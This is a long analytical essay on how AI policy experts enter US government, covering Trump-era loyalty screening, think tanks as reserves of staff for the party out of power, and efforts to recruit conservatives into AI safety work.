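Every modern president has filled political jobs mainly with allies, and administrations commonly ask applicants about their party. Trump's team went further, partly because many Republicans disagree with him, which makes party membership a poor guide to loyalty. His spokesman Steven Cheung defended this by arguing that private companies also want employees who believe in the mission.

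The Republican computer scientist may therefore fail the screening despite her party. An old post criticizing Trump could be enough to disqualify her. A fellowship funded by effective altruists might count against her too, because the administration attacked the movement in September 2026, although the published accounts of the screening predate those attacks. Having a former colleague in the White House would help a great deal. Brookings lists several officials who returned from Trump's first term, including Michael Kratsios, who directs White House science and technology policy.

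Screening for loyalty doesn't guarantee good vetting. Trump withdrew 54 of his 454 nominations in his first year back in office, which Brookings takes as a sign that the personnel office had missed problems. Appointees have also been leaving quickly. In the first 18 months, 934 people left Schedule C jobs and political Senior Executive Service posts, more than twice as many as under Obama or Biden, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *Quick exits*. With about 52 departures a month, candidates who missed the first round of hiring can still get in if they have the right references.

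### Career officials under a president of the other party

Party has mattered much less in hiring for career government jobs than for political appointments. *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations* (Spenkuch, Teso and Xu, 2023) matched federal personnel records from 1997 to 2019 with voter registrations. Political appointees were 49 percentage points more likely to be Democrats under a Democratic president than under a Republican one. Among career staff, the share of Democrats hardly changed when the president's party changed. The paper also found no evidence that civil servants advanced faster when their own party was in power. Appointees held only about 0.24 percent of all positions, so a mostly Democratic talent pool was no handicap for most federal jobs in those years.

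However, Spenkuch and colleagues found that cost overruns rose by about 1 percent of a contract's initial value, or 6 percent of the average overrun, when the procurement officer and the president belonged to different parties. They compared contracts that the same officers oversaw under presidents of their own party and under other presidents. A $10 million contract normally ran about $1.7 million over budget, so the difference would be around $100,000. The effect was concentrated in large, complicated contracts, for which an officer's effort matters most. Spenkuch and colleagues suspect low morale, because officers didn't receive harder contracts when the other party governed, and federal employees reported in surveys that they worked less hard and identified less with their agency's mission at such times.

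An engineer who tests AI models may lose some enthusiasm in the same way, though nobody has measured this. An agency would gain by replacing a scarce expert with a less capable supporter of the president only if the loss were much larger than it is among procurement officers.

These records end in 2019 and leave out the Defense Department, and the rules have since changed. In May 2025, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, introduced essay questions for applicants to jobs at grade GS-5 and above, which include many entry-level professional jobs. Lynch (2025), a Democratic congressman, told OPM that the essays amounted to a "blatant loyalty test" because applicants would have to express support for Trump.

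A larger change came in 2026 with Schedule Policy/Career, a new category for career staff who influence policy. These employees can't appeal their dismissal to the board that hears most such cases, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Schedule Policy/Career* (2026). Agencies must still generally follow competitive standards when hiring for these jobs. In June Trump moved about 8,000 employees into the category, far fewer than the 50,000 OPM had expected. Bednar (2026), in *Inside the Implementation of Schedule Policy/Career*, suspects that the administration started with a small group to improve its chances in court and will add others later.

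The order mostly affects managers. About 97 percent of the positions it covers are at GS-15, the top grade of the ordinary pay scale, or above. In its *Fact Sheet* (2026), the White House promises that agencies will ignore party when they remove people, and OPM says its rule prohibits loyalty tests. But agencies can also dismiss someone for "subversion of Presidential directives", which an unfriendly superior could read broadly. An AI manager who reports that a favored company's model is dangerous now has more reason to worry about her job. *Trump Moves 8,000 Feds into Schedule Policy/Career Roles* (McKenzie, 2026) describes a union's fear that employees will stop reporting waste and mismanagement for the same reason.

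The Commerce Department, which houses the government's AI testing center, is among the five departments with the most positions on the list. Junior testers are probably below the affected grades, but a senior manager at the center could be included. The courts may still undo the change. Protect Democracy's *Amended Complaint* (2026), filed three weeks after the order, argues that the president can't take away protections Congress gave to nonpolitical staff. Wagner's *Judge* (2026) reports that in October Judge Jesse Furman ruled against the administration in a separate dispute over firings based on the president's constitutional powers under Article II. If the new category survives, a Democratic president could use it in 2029 against managers hired under Trump.

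The number of political appointees has also grown. By the end of January 2026, Trump had 1,835 Schedule C appointees, the most in at least 40 years, while the number of career senior executives had fallen from 8,127 to 5,837 in a year. Some of the new appointees work in technology offices that career staff used to run, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *Precedent abandoned*. An expert who could once have led such an office as a civil servant may now need White House approval for the job.

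### Jobs open to people without a party record

Career technical jobs remain the largest opening for people with no party record. An agency that needs someone to test a model's hacking skills can judge candidates by their work. A career tester below the senior grades also still has the usual appeal rights. The Congressional Research Service and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, also hire specialists who serve both parties and stay when control of a chamber changes.

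Placement fellowships are the main way into Congress. Five TechCongress fellows moved into permanent staff jobs at the end of 2025, bringing the program's total to 35. One became a policy adviser on AI and export controls to Cynthia Lummis, a Republican senator from Wyoming, and another joined the office of Jan Schakowsky, an Illinois Democrat. Two went to committees, including one who works on export controls for House Foreign Affairs. TechCongress chooses fellows for their technical skill rather than service to a party, though some may have had political ties already. Most of the new jobs are for advisers and legislative assistants. Someone who stays and becomes a legislative director will have a party record by then, even if she arrived without one.

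Agencies often lend career specialists, known as detailees, to the White House. This is another route by which an AI expert could advise senior officials, without being a political appointee, but it has become less dependable. In January 2025 the administration sent home about 160 detailees at the National Security Council while it reviewed them. Senior officials asked career staff there whom they had voted for and which candidates they had given money to.

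## Think tanks as a reserve of staff for the party out of power

An AI expert who leaves a political job when her party loses the White House may wait four or eight years for another. A think tank can employ her in the meantime. She publishes proposals under her own name, testifies at hearings and briefs members of Congress, so the people who plan the next transition still know who she is. She also has time to write the detailed plans that officials are too busy to write.

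When the party wins, the think tank can offer the new president candidates from its own staff and elsewhere, along with executive orders ready to sign. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which hired many former Trump officials after he lost the 2020 election, prepared both. According to AFPI, its transition project began in June 2022, two and a half years before Trump returned to office. Former cabinet secretaries, general counsels and other senior officials led teams that wrote plans for federal departments. AFPI announced early on that it had begun drafting more than 50 executive orders. By April 2024 its president, Brooke Rollins, put the number at 298, according to ABC News' *How Trump's 'cabinet in waiting' has lived up to its reputation* (2025).

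### The Center for a New American Security before 2009

Two former Clinton administration officials, Kurt Campbell and Michèle Flournoy, founded the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in February 2007. Less than two years later, *Obama Dips Into Think Tank For Talent* (Dreazen, 2008) described CNAS as "a top farm team" for the incoming Obama administration.

Flournoy became under secretary of defense for policy. Two CNAS board members, Dennis Blair and William Lynn, became director of national intelligence and deputy secretary of defense, as CNAS (2009) announced. The center's chief operating officer, Nate Tibbits, went to the White House personnel office, which helps choose other appointees. Matthews reported in *Nathaniel Fick* that by June, eleven former CNAS officials worked in the administration or were awaiting confirmation, and the center's website listed only eleven remaining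 experts. Four former CNAS staff worked under Flournoy at the Pentagon. Inside Defense noted that one of them, Shawn Brimley, had published an article with her the previous fall.

Counts like these exaggerate what a think tank achieves. Harvard's Belfer Center also listed Flournoy among its alumni, so two institutions could take credit for the same appointment. Flournoy's experience as a Clinton official might have got her the job even if she hadn't founded a think tank. Her think tank's contribution is easier to see in someone like Brimley, whose future boss had already worked with him.

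Both founders later returned to CNAS. Campbell joined Flournoy on the board in 2013 (CNAS, 2013), and Flournoy became chief executive the next year, hoping to influence the 2016 election debate (Hudson, 2014, *With Move to Think Tank, Flournoy Looks to 2016*). The Democrats lost that election, but CNAS board member James Mattis and senior fellow Elbridge Colby went to Trump's Defense Department (ProPublica, *Center for a New American Security*). CNAS calls itself nonpartisan, and its ties to people in both parties made it useful to more than one president.

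### The Center for Security and Emerging Technology before 2021

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown think tank started in 2019 with Open Philanthropy funding, was about two years old when Joe Biden took office. CSET reported that its founding director, Jason Matheny, took three technology and national security titles in the White House, and that Tarun Chhabra, a former senior fellow, became the National Security Council's senior director for technology.

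Matheny then brought in Ben Buchanan, who ran CSET's project on AI and cybersecurity. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that Buchanan came on loan under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which also allows outside fellows to work in agencies. Georgetown continued to pay him, and the government reimbursed the university each month. He later became Biden's special adviser on AI and helped design the limits on advanced chip exports to China.

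Open Philanthropy gave CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021. Anthropic, in which Moskovitz had invested, supported the chip limits. In 2024, Ted Cruz wrote to federal agencies that AI fellows on such loans might be shaping policy for their organizations' funders. Buchanan replied that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. He added that Trump had hired AI experts under the same law.

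Because of the reimbursement, taxpayers rather than donors paid for Buchanan's work in the White House. The donors had their influence earlier, when they built a center that employed people with his interests. As the Washington Examiner itself acknowledged, donors often support people who already agree with them.

### Heritage and the America First Policy Institute before 2025

AFPI placed more of its own people in Trump's second administration than the Heritage Foundation did, although Heritage is better known for preparing for it, because of Project 2025 and its database of candidates. *Mapping the Authoritarian Movement*, by the Global Project Against Hate and Extremism, an advocacy group that strongly opposes both organizations, counted 27 former AFPI officials in the new administration, 17 contributors to Project 2025's policy plan and eight people from Heritage. It looked only at senior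 leaders and board members, so the real numbers are probably higher.

Trump chose Rollins for secretary of agriculture. He also chose AFPI's chairwoman, Linda McMahon, for secretary of education and Pam Bondi, who led its legal work, for attorney general. At least six former AFPI staff took senior posts in the Department of Education under McMahon.

At least 27 of AFPI's people had worked in Trump's first administration, so the institute mostly kept experienced officials together rather than training new ones. It could also preserve the policies they had written. James Sherk worked on Schedule F, the forerunner of Schedule Policy/Career, during the first term. He directed an AFPI center while Trump was out of office, then joined the White House Domestic Policy Council in 2025, a year before Schedule Policy/Career took effect.

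None of the jobs on the advocacy group's list is in AI policy. AFPI has since added an AI policy director, Yusuf Mahmood, whom the Daily Herald quoted on preempting state laws, but its large reserve of staff in 2025 covered other subjects.

### Dean Ball and the Foundation for American Innovation

The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) is a right-leaning think tank that specializes in technology. Its donors include the conservative Scaife and Bradley foundations as well as the Hewlett Foundation, according to LittleSis, a database of ties among powerful people. FAI (2025) told supporters that one of its researchers co-wrote recommendations in early 2025 for carrying out Trump's plan to speed up environmental reviews.

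The clearest link between the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) and Trump's AI staff is Dean Ball, who joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy in April 2025. He had worked on AI at the Mercatus Center, a research center at George Mason University, according to MeriTalk. He played a large role in writing the AI Action Plan and resigned on August 11, less than three weeks after its publication, to become a senior fellow at FAI. MeriTalk described this as a return to the foundation. In June 2026 he announced that he would lead a new OpenAI team working on the company's policy and internal governance (Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026)). He kept a role at FAI, according to The Next Web (2026).

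Ball spent only four months in government. A think tank makes such a short stay practical, because an expert can join the government for one project and have somewhere to work when it ends. Ball's old office has little power of its own. A former staff member told Statecraft that it controls no budget and that people in the White House care little about job titles. Someone who can draft a national plan quickly may have more influence there than their rank suggests.

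### AI posts in 2021 and 2025

No complete list of AI appointments exists for either year, but published accounts identify eight people who took White House jobs in AI or closely related technology policy.

| Official | White House role | Background |
|---|---|---|
| **2021** | | |
| Jason Matheny | Technology and national security | Think tank (CSET) |
| Tarun Chhabra | Technology and national security | Think tank (CSET) |
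| Ben Buchanan | AI policy, on loan | Think tank (CSET) |
| **2025** | | |
| David Sacks | AI czar | Technology industry |
| Sriram Krishnan | AI adviser | Technology industry |
| Michael Kratsios | Director of science and technology policy | Technology industry (Scale AI) |
| Lynne Parker | Science and technology policy | Earlier federal AI posts |
| Dean Ball | AI adviser | Research center (Mercatus) |

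All three officials from 2021 came from a think tank, compared with one of the five from 2025. But the 2021 sample is biased because its names come from accounts of CSET. Pirate Wires later identified 35 Biden staff who had been involved in AI policy at some point in his term, so the three from CSET may have been a small minority.

The 2025 names are less biased. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) describes Sacks and Krishnan as key architects of Trump's AI agenda. Kratsios had been a managing director at Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI, according to Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration*. Technology companies and investment firms therefore filled much of the role in AI that AFPI filled in education or agriculture. Kratsios and Parker had also worked on technology in Trump's first White House, and FedScoop's *Lynne Parker exits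 White House following publication of AI plan* notes that Parker had been the founding director of its AI office. Matheny and Chhabra had held federal jobs too. Half of the eight were therefore returning to government, and think tanks were only one of the places where they could work in the meantime.

### Where Biden's AI officials went

Pirate Wires found that most of Biden's top AI officials went to universities and think tanks after January 2025, and some to AI companies. Several of the best known now have ties to Anthropic. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the AI Safety Institute, joined the company in March 2025, and Buchanan advises it, according to The Daily Beast. He is also a professor at Johns Hopkins University (AbeBooks' *Ben Buchanan*). Chhabra heads Anthropic's national security policy and is a visiting fellow at the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, according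 to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Tarun Chhabra Bio* (2026). Matheny left the White House in 2022 and runs RAND.

The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group that opposes moves from government into the AI industry, listed 98 former senior officials in its tracker, *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026), as of August 3, 2026. By August 12, the total had passed 100, including 22 at OpenAI, 14 at Anthropic and nine at Meta, according to the group's *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026).

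The tracker covers senior officials from any field and counts chipmakers, lobbying groups and investment firms as part of the industry, so these figures don't show how many of Biden's AI experts joined AI companies. One of the nine former officials at Meta, for example, had worked on European affairs at the State Department. Others have directly relevant experience, including two OpenAI employees who came from the Commerce Department's program to subsidize chip factories.

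A job at an AI company keeps an expert close to the technology, and a donor doesn't have to pay for it. But it may make her harder to appoint. The Revolving Door Project wants the next Democratic administration to keep people from AI companies out of senior jobs, especially in AI policy and procurement. Hiring experts from the party out of power can also cause the company trouble with the governing party. Varnham O'Regan reports in *As Tech Leaders Flatter Trump, Anthropic Takes a Cooler Approach* that Anthropic's hiring of former Biden staff annoyed Trump's AI officials in 2025, and the company then looked for a Republican to run its government relations.

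### The Democratic bench for 2029

Democrats had few plans for AI when the 2026 campaign began. Asked in May what his party would do differently if it won Congress, Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts answered that it would hold hearings (Axios' *Democrats' AI strategy is MIA* (2026)). Several groups are now trying to supply both policies and people:

- The American Innovation Policy Forum, which alumni of the Obama and Biden administrations launched in July 2026, planned to have fellows brief lawmakers on AI from the fall. Its founder, Alex Roark, worked at the Federal Communications Commission under Biden. Former senior officials advise the fellows, according to Axios' *Obama-Biden alumni launch AI policy initiative* (2026).
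- Project 2029, a Democratic answer to Project 2025, had recruited 200 people for its working groups by February 2026 but kept most of their names secret (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). It began with a plan for children's safety online and promised an AI agenda later, as Semafor reported.
- Third Way, a center-left think tank, has a senior adviser for AI, Mike Sexton, who has written a party agenda on the subject (Sexton, in *An AI Agenda for a New Era*).

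ABC News reported that after the midterms, Tomorrow Together also announced a research effort with an initial cost of $1.1 million. The research is mainly about how to talk to voters, so it may improve campaign messages without training anyone to run an agency's tests.

Democrats have started about as early as AFPI did. AFPI's personnel work began 31 months before the inauguration it was preparing for, and the American Innovation Policy Forum appeared 30 months before January 2029. But the forum is the only one of these efforts that clearly combines AI policy with a group of fellows, and two and a half years is not long to train people who know little about AI. The committee jobs that Democrats will fill in January 2027 could give many more people experience in AI policy.

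### Money, loyalty and factions

A reserve needs donors who will pay for years without knowing whether any of its staff will be appointed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a think tank employs ten AI experts for four years at $300,000 each per year, or $12 million in total. If the party has an even chance of winning and would then appoint four of them, the donors can expect two appointments on average, at $6 million each. The experts' research has value even if their party loses, but a donor who cares only about appointments could reasonably prefer fellowships, which put people in government at once.

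AFPI is an example of how much it can cost to maintain a whole administration in waiting. It raised about $30 million in 2023 and spent $23 million. According to the financial disclosures available to ABC News in January 2025, it had paid nearly $2.6 million to people about to join the administration. Bondi reported $520,000 of that.

A think tank that hopes to staff an administration depends on the goodwill of the politician who would lead it, which can make loyalty more valuable than expertise. AFPI defended Trump through his court cases, and its project promised officials who were both "America First leaders" and experienced in government. One person can be both loyal and expert, but in AI policy the two are likely to conflict when an expert finds that her party's favorite proposal won't work. Publishing the finding would show the judgment a government needs, but she may lose her place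 on the list of candidates for government jobs.

People loyal to the winning candidate can still miss out on a post, and so can whole factions of the party. Richard Danzig, a campaign adviser to Barack Obama, was a leading candidate for defense secretary until Obama kept Robert Gates, who had served under George W. Bush. Danzig became chairman of CNAS instead, as *Next Round of DoD Leaders?* (2009) recounts. Dreyfuss, in *Obama's New Team at State, Defense, NSC*, complained that Obama was considering nobody from the party's antiwar wing. In 2025 Leicht described Republican national security experts as far out of favor with Trump's White House, where the tech right had defeated their calls for tighter controls on chip exports.

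An appointee may also have less influence than expected. Keith Kellogg of AFPI helped write a plan to end the war in Ukraine, and Trump made him envoy to Ukraine and Russia. By March 2025 Trump had narrowed the job to Ukraine, reportedly after the Kremlin objected to Kellogg. People can also get appointed after a campaign publicly rejects their work. Trump's campaign leaders were angry about Project 2025, yet many people who wrote it got top jobs.

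Democrats could face the same problem in 2029. A president from the party's left might refuse to appoint anyone who had worked for OpenAI, while a centrist might consider a critic of the whole industry too hostile to appoint. Project 2029 tries to avoid this by taking ideas from across the party, but Fox News has already reported complaints about the involvement of Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser. Leicht's advice to fund separate organizations for different camps applies within a party too.

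### How each party's think tanks use science

Think tanks also supply evidence, and the two parties' think tanks draw on very different research. *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy* (Furnas, LaPira and Wang, 2025) examined 49,345 documents from congressional committees and 191,118 from 121 think tanks with a clear ideological lean, up to 2021. Documents from Democratic-controlled committees were nearly 1.8 times as likely to cite a scientific paper as those from Republican-controlled committees, and documents from left-leaning think tanks were more than five times as likely as those from right-leaning ones. When a committee passed from Republican to Democratic control, it cited science 196 more times on average in the next two-year Congress.

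Only 5 to 6 percent of the papers had citations from both sides. Some of the low overlap was unavoidable because many papers had only one citation, but Furnas and colleagues estimated that 12 to 13 percent would have had citations from both sides if party made no difference. Furnas and Wang (2026) later found a similar gap, with 6.7 percent observed and about 14 percent expected.

The parties' different priorities don't fully explain why their think tanks cite different research. Two think tank reports on the minimum wage, one from each side, cited 62 papers between them, and only one paper appeared in both. The left-leaning report mostly cited research on who gains from a higher wage, while the right-leaning one cited research on lost jobs, so a legislator who read only one report would have missed much of the evidence on the other question.

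Trust probably matters as well. Furnas and colleagues surveyed about 3,500 congressional staff, officials, lobbyists and others involved in policy. Forty-four percent of the Democrats completely trusted scientists to produce unbiased and accurate knowledge, compared with 10 percent of the Republicans. But Republicans may also have fewer useful papers to cite, since most scientists are Democrats and may study questions that interest Democrats. Citations also don't show whether a paper changed anyone's mind or was added to support a decision already made. The study also left out centrist and nonpartisan think tanks, where the overlap in citations may be greater.

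The documents predate most of the current debate on AI, so the gap on AI may be smaller or larger. If the gap is similar, a published study of how well a model can hack a power grid will reach Democratic staff more easily than Republican staff. In congressional documents, the overlap between the parties reached the expected level only for papers with at least 14 citations, which very few papers get. Safety researchers who want Republicans to use their results will usually need someone at a right-leaning think tank who reads technical papers and thinks they are worth citing.

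## Recruiting conservatives since 2024 and why it is hard

AI safety had very few conservatives when Trump won the 2024 election. Several groups have since tried to persuade conservatives, hire them or teach them about AI. The largest announced budget pays for advertising, while the programs that train people are small.

### Briefings and advertisements

For several months in 2024, starting before the election, AE Studio staff briefed people from the House task force on AI, senior congressional aides and think tank researchers, according to *Making a conservative case for alignment*. They first explained technical basics, such as how little anyone understands about the inside of an AI model, and held back their policy requests because listeners needed time to absorb the implications. They called themselves "conservative-leaning voices" and said they were fairly new to policy. The post doesn't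 give the number of meetings or mention any new hires or officials who changed a vote.

Public First Action, the nonprofit behind the Public First network, has far more money, and one of its founders, Chris Stewart, is a former Republican congressman. Its $15 million conservative project of July 2026 came to a little under a fifth of the total in Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). More than $7 million of the project's money paid for a first round of advertisements featuring four Republicans, including Josh Hawley and Tom Cotton, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI safety group launches $15 million campaign for Republicans*. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) says the group also planned more advertisements and polls of conservative opinion. Neither report mentions money for hiring or training. The advertisements may make it safer for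 senators to support testing of AI models, but senators would still need aides who understand the tests.

Four days after the announcement, Anthropic gave Public First Action a second $20 million, on the condition that neither gift be used to influence an election (Anthropic, 2026). Public First Action must therefore use other donors' money for candidate advertisements, although a Republican who distrusts AI companies may not care about the distinction.

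### Humans First

Humans First hired conservatives. The idea for the group came out of talks in the summer of 2025 between Joe Allen, a former colleague of Steve Bannon, and two leaders of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that has no connection to the government's testing center. In January 2026, two of the nonprofit's staff registered the group in California, and the nonprofit lent it money to start, according to Transformer.

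Humans First initially had a conservative wing under Amy Kremer and a progressive wing under the organizer Alexander McCoy. They appeared together in a New York church hall in March, but a month later Humans First became a purely conservative group under Kremer, according to the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026). Kremer said the left and the right used different words and worked in completely different ways. The progressive wing was to become a separate organization, but McCoy has left it. Allen left too, because he wanted a nonpartisan movement.

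The conservative group then took on six advisers and staff, including Chris Barron, who spoke for Trump's 2016 campaign in the media, and Sarah Makin, a senior adviser in his first administration. Its Florida director, Alice Rothbauer, is vice chairman of a county Republican party, according to Spitfire News. These people know how to organize Republicans, but published descriptions of their careers mention campaigns and party work and nothing that would qualify them to evaluate an AI model.

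Humans First has produced a letter to Trump, a day of protests and a policy platform within a few months, and Kremer has lobbied members of Congress in person. In the summer she told Transformer that the group had not yet repaid its loan, and she would not say how large the loan was.

### The Alliance for Secure AI

The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, brought Republicans and Democrats together in one organization. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, helped organize the early Tea Party protests and ran Republican senator John Cornyn's 2014 campaign. He also recommended Kremer to the people setting up Humans First.

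A March 2026 copy of the Alliance for Secure AI's *Meet the Team* page lists ten people. Four had worked for Republicans or limited-government groups, and one of these four had been head of digital media for the speaker of the House. Another four had worked for Democrats, one of them on Kamala Harris's presidential campaign. The party of the other two is unclear from their biographies. One of the four who had worked for Democrats, press secretary Stephanie Justice, has since moved to Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which lists her as policy communications manager.

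The Alliance's staff of ten was therefore about as politically balanced as possible, under a Republican chief executive. Its hiring shows that experienced Republicans will take jobs in AI safety advocacy. Because most of its staff work in communications or politics, it gives much less evidence about whether Republicans with technical training would do so.

### Courses for conservatives

The clearest attempt to train conservatives comes from the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a right-leaning technology think tank. Its *Conservative AI Policy Fellowship* is a part-time course that conservative policy professionals in Washington take while keeping their jobs. They meet over lunch or dinner for eight weeks, go on a weekend retreat and write a two-page memo. The summer 2026 course had 20 places and offered each fellow a $1,500 stipend, so stipends cost at most $30,000, although FAI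 also paid for meals and the retreat. By comparison, Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for the first group of Horizon fellows, who worked full time.

FAI lists 38 fellows and alumni from its summer 2025 and winter 2026 groups, with their jobs:

| Employer | Fellows and alumni |
|---|---|
| Personal offices of Republican members of Congress | 9 |
| Congressional committees | 6 |
| White House, federal departments and agencies | 6 |
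| Think tanks and advocacy groups | 11 |
| Other | 6 |

The alumni on committee staff include the general counsel of the Senate Commerce Committee. Another alumnus, Aiden Buzzetti, is president of the Bull Moose Project, which has published some of the harshest attacks on effective altruist money, so he seems very unlikely to apply to Horizon.

The course takes two to four hours a week for eight weeks, or 16 to 32 hours in total, and requires no technical background. That is enough time for a lawyer to learn what an export control on chips does, but not how to test a model for dangerous abilities. Only four of the 38 had "AI" in their job titles.

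The course seems to have been renamed the *Super Intelligence Policy Fellowship* to match Trump's preferred term. The fellowship, run by the Foundation for American Innovation, has the same length, stipend and audience, and took applications until October 30, 2026, for a group starting in the winter. It asks applicants to show that they can "engage seriously with competing perspectives", which is a useful test for any program that selects people partly by outlook.

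Other efforts are harder to assess. R Street, a free-market think tank, held evening sessions on AI in elections, energy and public health in the summer of 2026 as part of its *Congressional Fellowship in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy*. MATS, a program that trains AI safety researchers, offers a group of projects supervised by FAI's Samuel Hammond. One project suggested in MATS's *FAI AI Team* is "Conservative / center-right AI talent development and rapid placement", so at least part of the safety community has accepted that conservatives should do the recruiting.

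### Horizon and its main funder

Horizon seems to have made no public promise to recruit more conservatives. More than 90 percent of its alumni went on to full-time jobs in policy and government. Its 2026 call for applicants, as Binghamton University relayed it, lists FAI and the House committee on China among the places where fellows have worked. A year at FAI will teach a progressive fellow a great deal about conservatives, but it will not change her politics.

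When Horizon's main early funder took the name Coefficient Giving, critics went on naming Dustin Moskovitz.

### Where recruiters look

AI safety has recruited mostly in places with few conservatives, such as universities. The psychology professor who addressed the National Conservatism Conference joked there that only four or five conservatives were left in academia.

FAI's course is good evidence that the shortage comes partly from where recruiters look. It found 38 people in two rounds, most of them already working in or around the government. Some probably called themselves conservative only because the course asked for conservatives, but offices such as Hawley's had already hired several of them. The list lacks people who have built or tested AI systems. A recruiter can find a Republican lawyer interested in AI on Capitol Hill within weeks, but Republicans who can design a test for loss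 of control are much rarer, and a lunch course will not teach that skill.

### Effective altruist money

Humans First shows how much a connection to effective altruism can hurt a group. Coefficient Giving donated more than $10.5 million to the Center for AI Safety between November 2022 and early 2024, according to Transformer. Critics concluded that Moskovitz was indirectly paying for Kremer's group. The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* treated even Allen's recruitment as proof of how sophisticated the operation was. Berrien wrote in *Fake MAGA?*, published in the conservative Daily Wire, that Humans First "poses as conservative" and used a leftist network to organize its protests.

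Kremer replied that Moskovitz had given the Center for AI Safety nothing for several years, that she had taken no money from him, and that Humans First was already independent when she joined. Her first two claims may well be right. Her claim about independence is less convincing, because members of the center had asked Steinhauser and others to suggest who could lead the conservative wing, and the center's loan was still outstanding in the summer.

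The criticism appeared mostly in posts on X and private conversations in Washington, but Transformer thinks it played a significant role in ending the joint organization. People outside Washington seemed to care much less. At a protest in New Jersey in July, hardly anyone who spoke to Transformer knew more about Humans First than its name. So a group's funding source may matter little when it is trying to draw crowds, but it matters more to someone seeking a job from the officials who read those posts.

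A conservative who takes a job with such a group may also have to answer for opinions she doesn't hold. Some effective altruists have argued for open borders, as Forlini notes, and the movement's opponents have used this against it on social media.

### Career risk

A Republican who criticizes AI companies may offend people who can block her next job. David Sacks, then Trump's AI czar, called Humans First "a censorship power play" on X half an hour into the group's New York meeting, according to NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*. The White House checks applicants' social media for disloyalty, so a young aide might reasonably wonder whether signing an open letter would count against her.

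Kremer says many people who took money from large AI companies are afraid to speak out. She named nobody, and no published survey of Republican staff has covered this. Some politicians accept the risk. Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, reported in November that seven of the 26 founding members of a House caucus on AI safety are Republicans. But the risk is greater for aides, who depend on the goodwill of employers rather than voters.

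The risk may also be falling, now that Sacks has stepped back and the AI adviser Sriram Krishnan has left the White House. But working for a safety group with effective altruist donors is riskier than it was a year earlier, because the administration attacked effective altruism in September.

### Social culture

When the psychology professor posted his conference talk online for effective altruists and AI safety researchers, several people welcomed his attempt to reach conservatives, but others objected to how he had done it. He had listed rationalists, an online community that many safety researchers belong to, among those who wanted to replace God with a machine. One reader thought his claims about artificial girlfriends were untrue of most large AI companies and relied on conservatives' worst stereotypes of liberals.

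Although some of this criticism was fair, a conservative reading it might conclude that the community wants his audience but not his way of talking. Some progressives were uncomfortable too. Before the New Jersey protest, they wrote to a local organizer that they feared Humans First supported things they opposed, such as immigration raids and war.

People who left would provide better evidence on culture, but nobody has asked the right-leaning people who dropped out of the EA Survey why they did. It's therefore unclear whether conservatives leave because colleagues are rude to them, because they find the work unpersuasive, or because they get a better job offer elsewhere.

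### Rival offers

Conservatives interested in AI have other places to work. One alumnus of FAI's course works at Palantir, and two work at the America First Policy Institute (AFPI). In November 2025, AFPI announced a three-year AI initiative of at least $10 million, which it called the conservative movement's largest investment in AI policy, workforce development and technology leadership (America First Policy Institute, 2025). Dean Ball, probably the best-known right-of-center expert on AI policy, went to OpenAI.

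The tech right can also offer access to rich and powerful people. According to Gage, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of an investment firm, each gave $25 million to the industry's super PAC network. An ambitious Republican may reasonably expect more from connections like these than from a safety nonprofit. Published figures don't show how many people have turned down safety jobs for this reason or how salaries compare. But if a safety job also makes a later appointment less likely, the nonprofit would have to pay more than its rivals to be equally attractive.

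### Genuine conservatives and imitators

AE Studio reported that Republicans took AI risk seriously "when we approached as authentically in-group", and advised others to build real relationships instead of "feigning allegiance". The advice is sensible, but AE Studio's meetings are weak evidence that genuine conservatives persuade better than imitators. No imitators took part for comparison, and the only account of the meetings is AE Studio's own.

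In a second case, critics called Kremer's group, Humans First, a fake because of who had started it, even though few people doubt that she is a real Trump supporter. She helped organize the rally that preceded the attack on the Capitol on January 6, 2021. Jordan Schachtel, who publishes The Dossier, wrote that an authentic movement can't change its ideology, "but you can change the wrapper on a product."

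Her record also puts off some Republicans. Nathan Leamer, who helps lead the advocacy arm of the industry's super PAC, compared her to the officer who led the storming of the Bastille. He had a professional interest in attacking her, but Transformer found that other free-market Republicans disliked her biography too. The staff of a business-minded committee chairman may therefore see the person most credible to Trump's base as one of the least credible.

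A third kind of messenger, the outsider who is open about her politics, gets little attention in this debate. A progressive engineer can tell a Republican office how she votes, explain what she knows about AI, and leave the political decisions to the member. TechCongress's record suggests that offices will listen to people who don't claim to share their politics.

In an experiment, Republican aides could watch the same briefing from the same speaker, with a biography that described her as a longtime conservative, a progressive, or a progressive who had recently joined a conservative group. If aides responded worst to the recent convert, safety groups would do better to send their progressives as they are than to coach them. The researchers would have to tell the aides afterward that the biographies were invented.

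### Separate institutions and conservative donors

Separate conservative institutions avoid most of the suspicion, as long as they have their own donors. Kremer's group separated its staff from the progressives but still owed money to its founders. Axios' *New conservative group launches push for tougher AI rules* (2026) reports that Alliance for a Better Future started with conservative groups and children's online safety campaigners as members.

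A separate institution duplicates overhead, since two organizations need two executive directors, two fundraisers and two sets of lawyers. Funders also lose control over the curriculum, which may focus on other subjects. FAI's course has a session called "Safety & Family", which is about children, and others on energy, competition with China, defense and jobs. No session is devoted to loss of control over AI systems. Someone who paid for such a course to reduce catastrophic risk would have to accept that some graduates will oppose every rule she favors.

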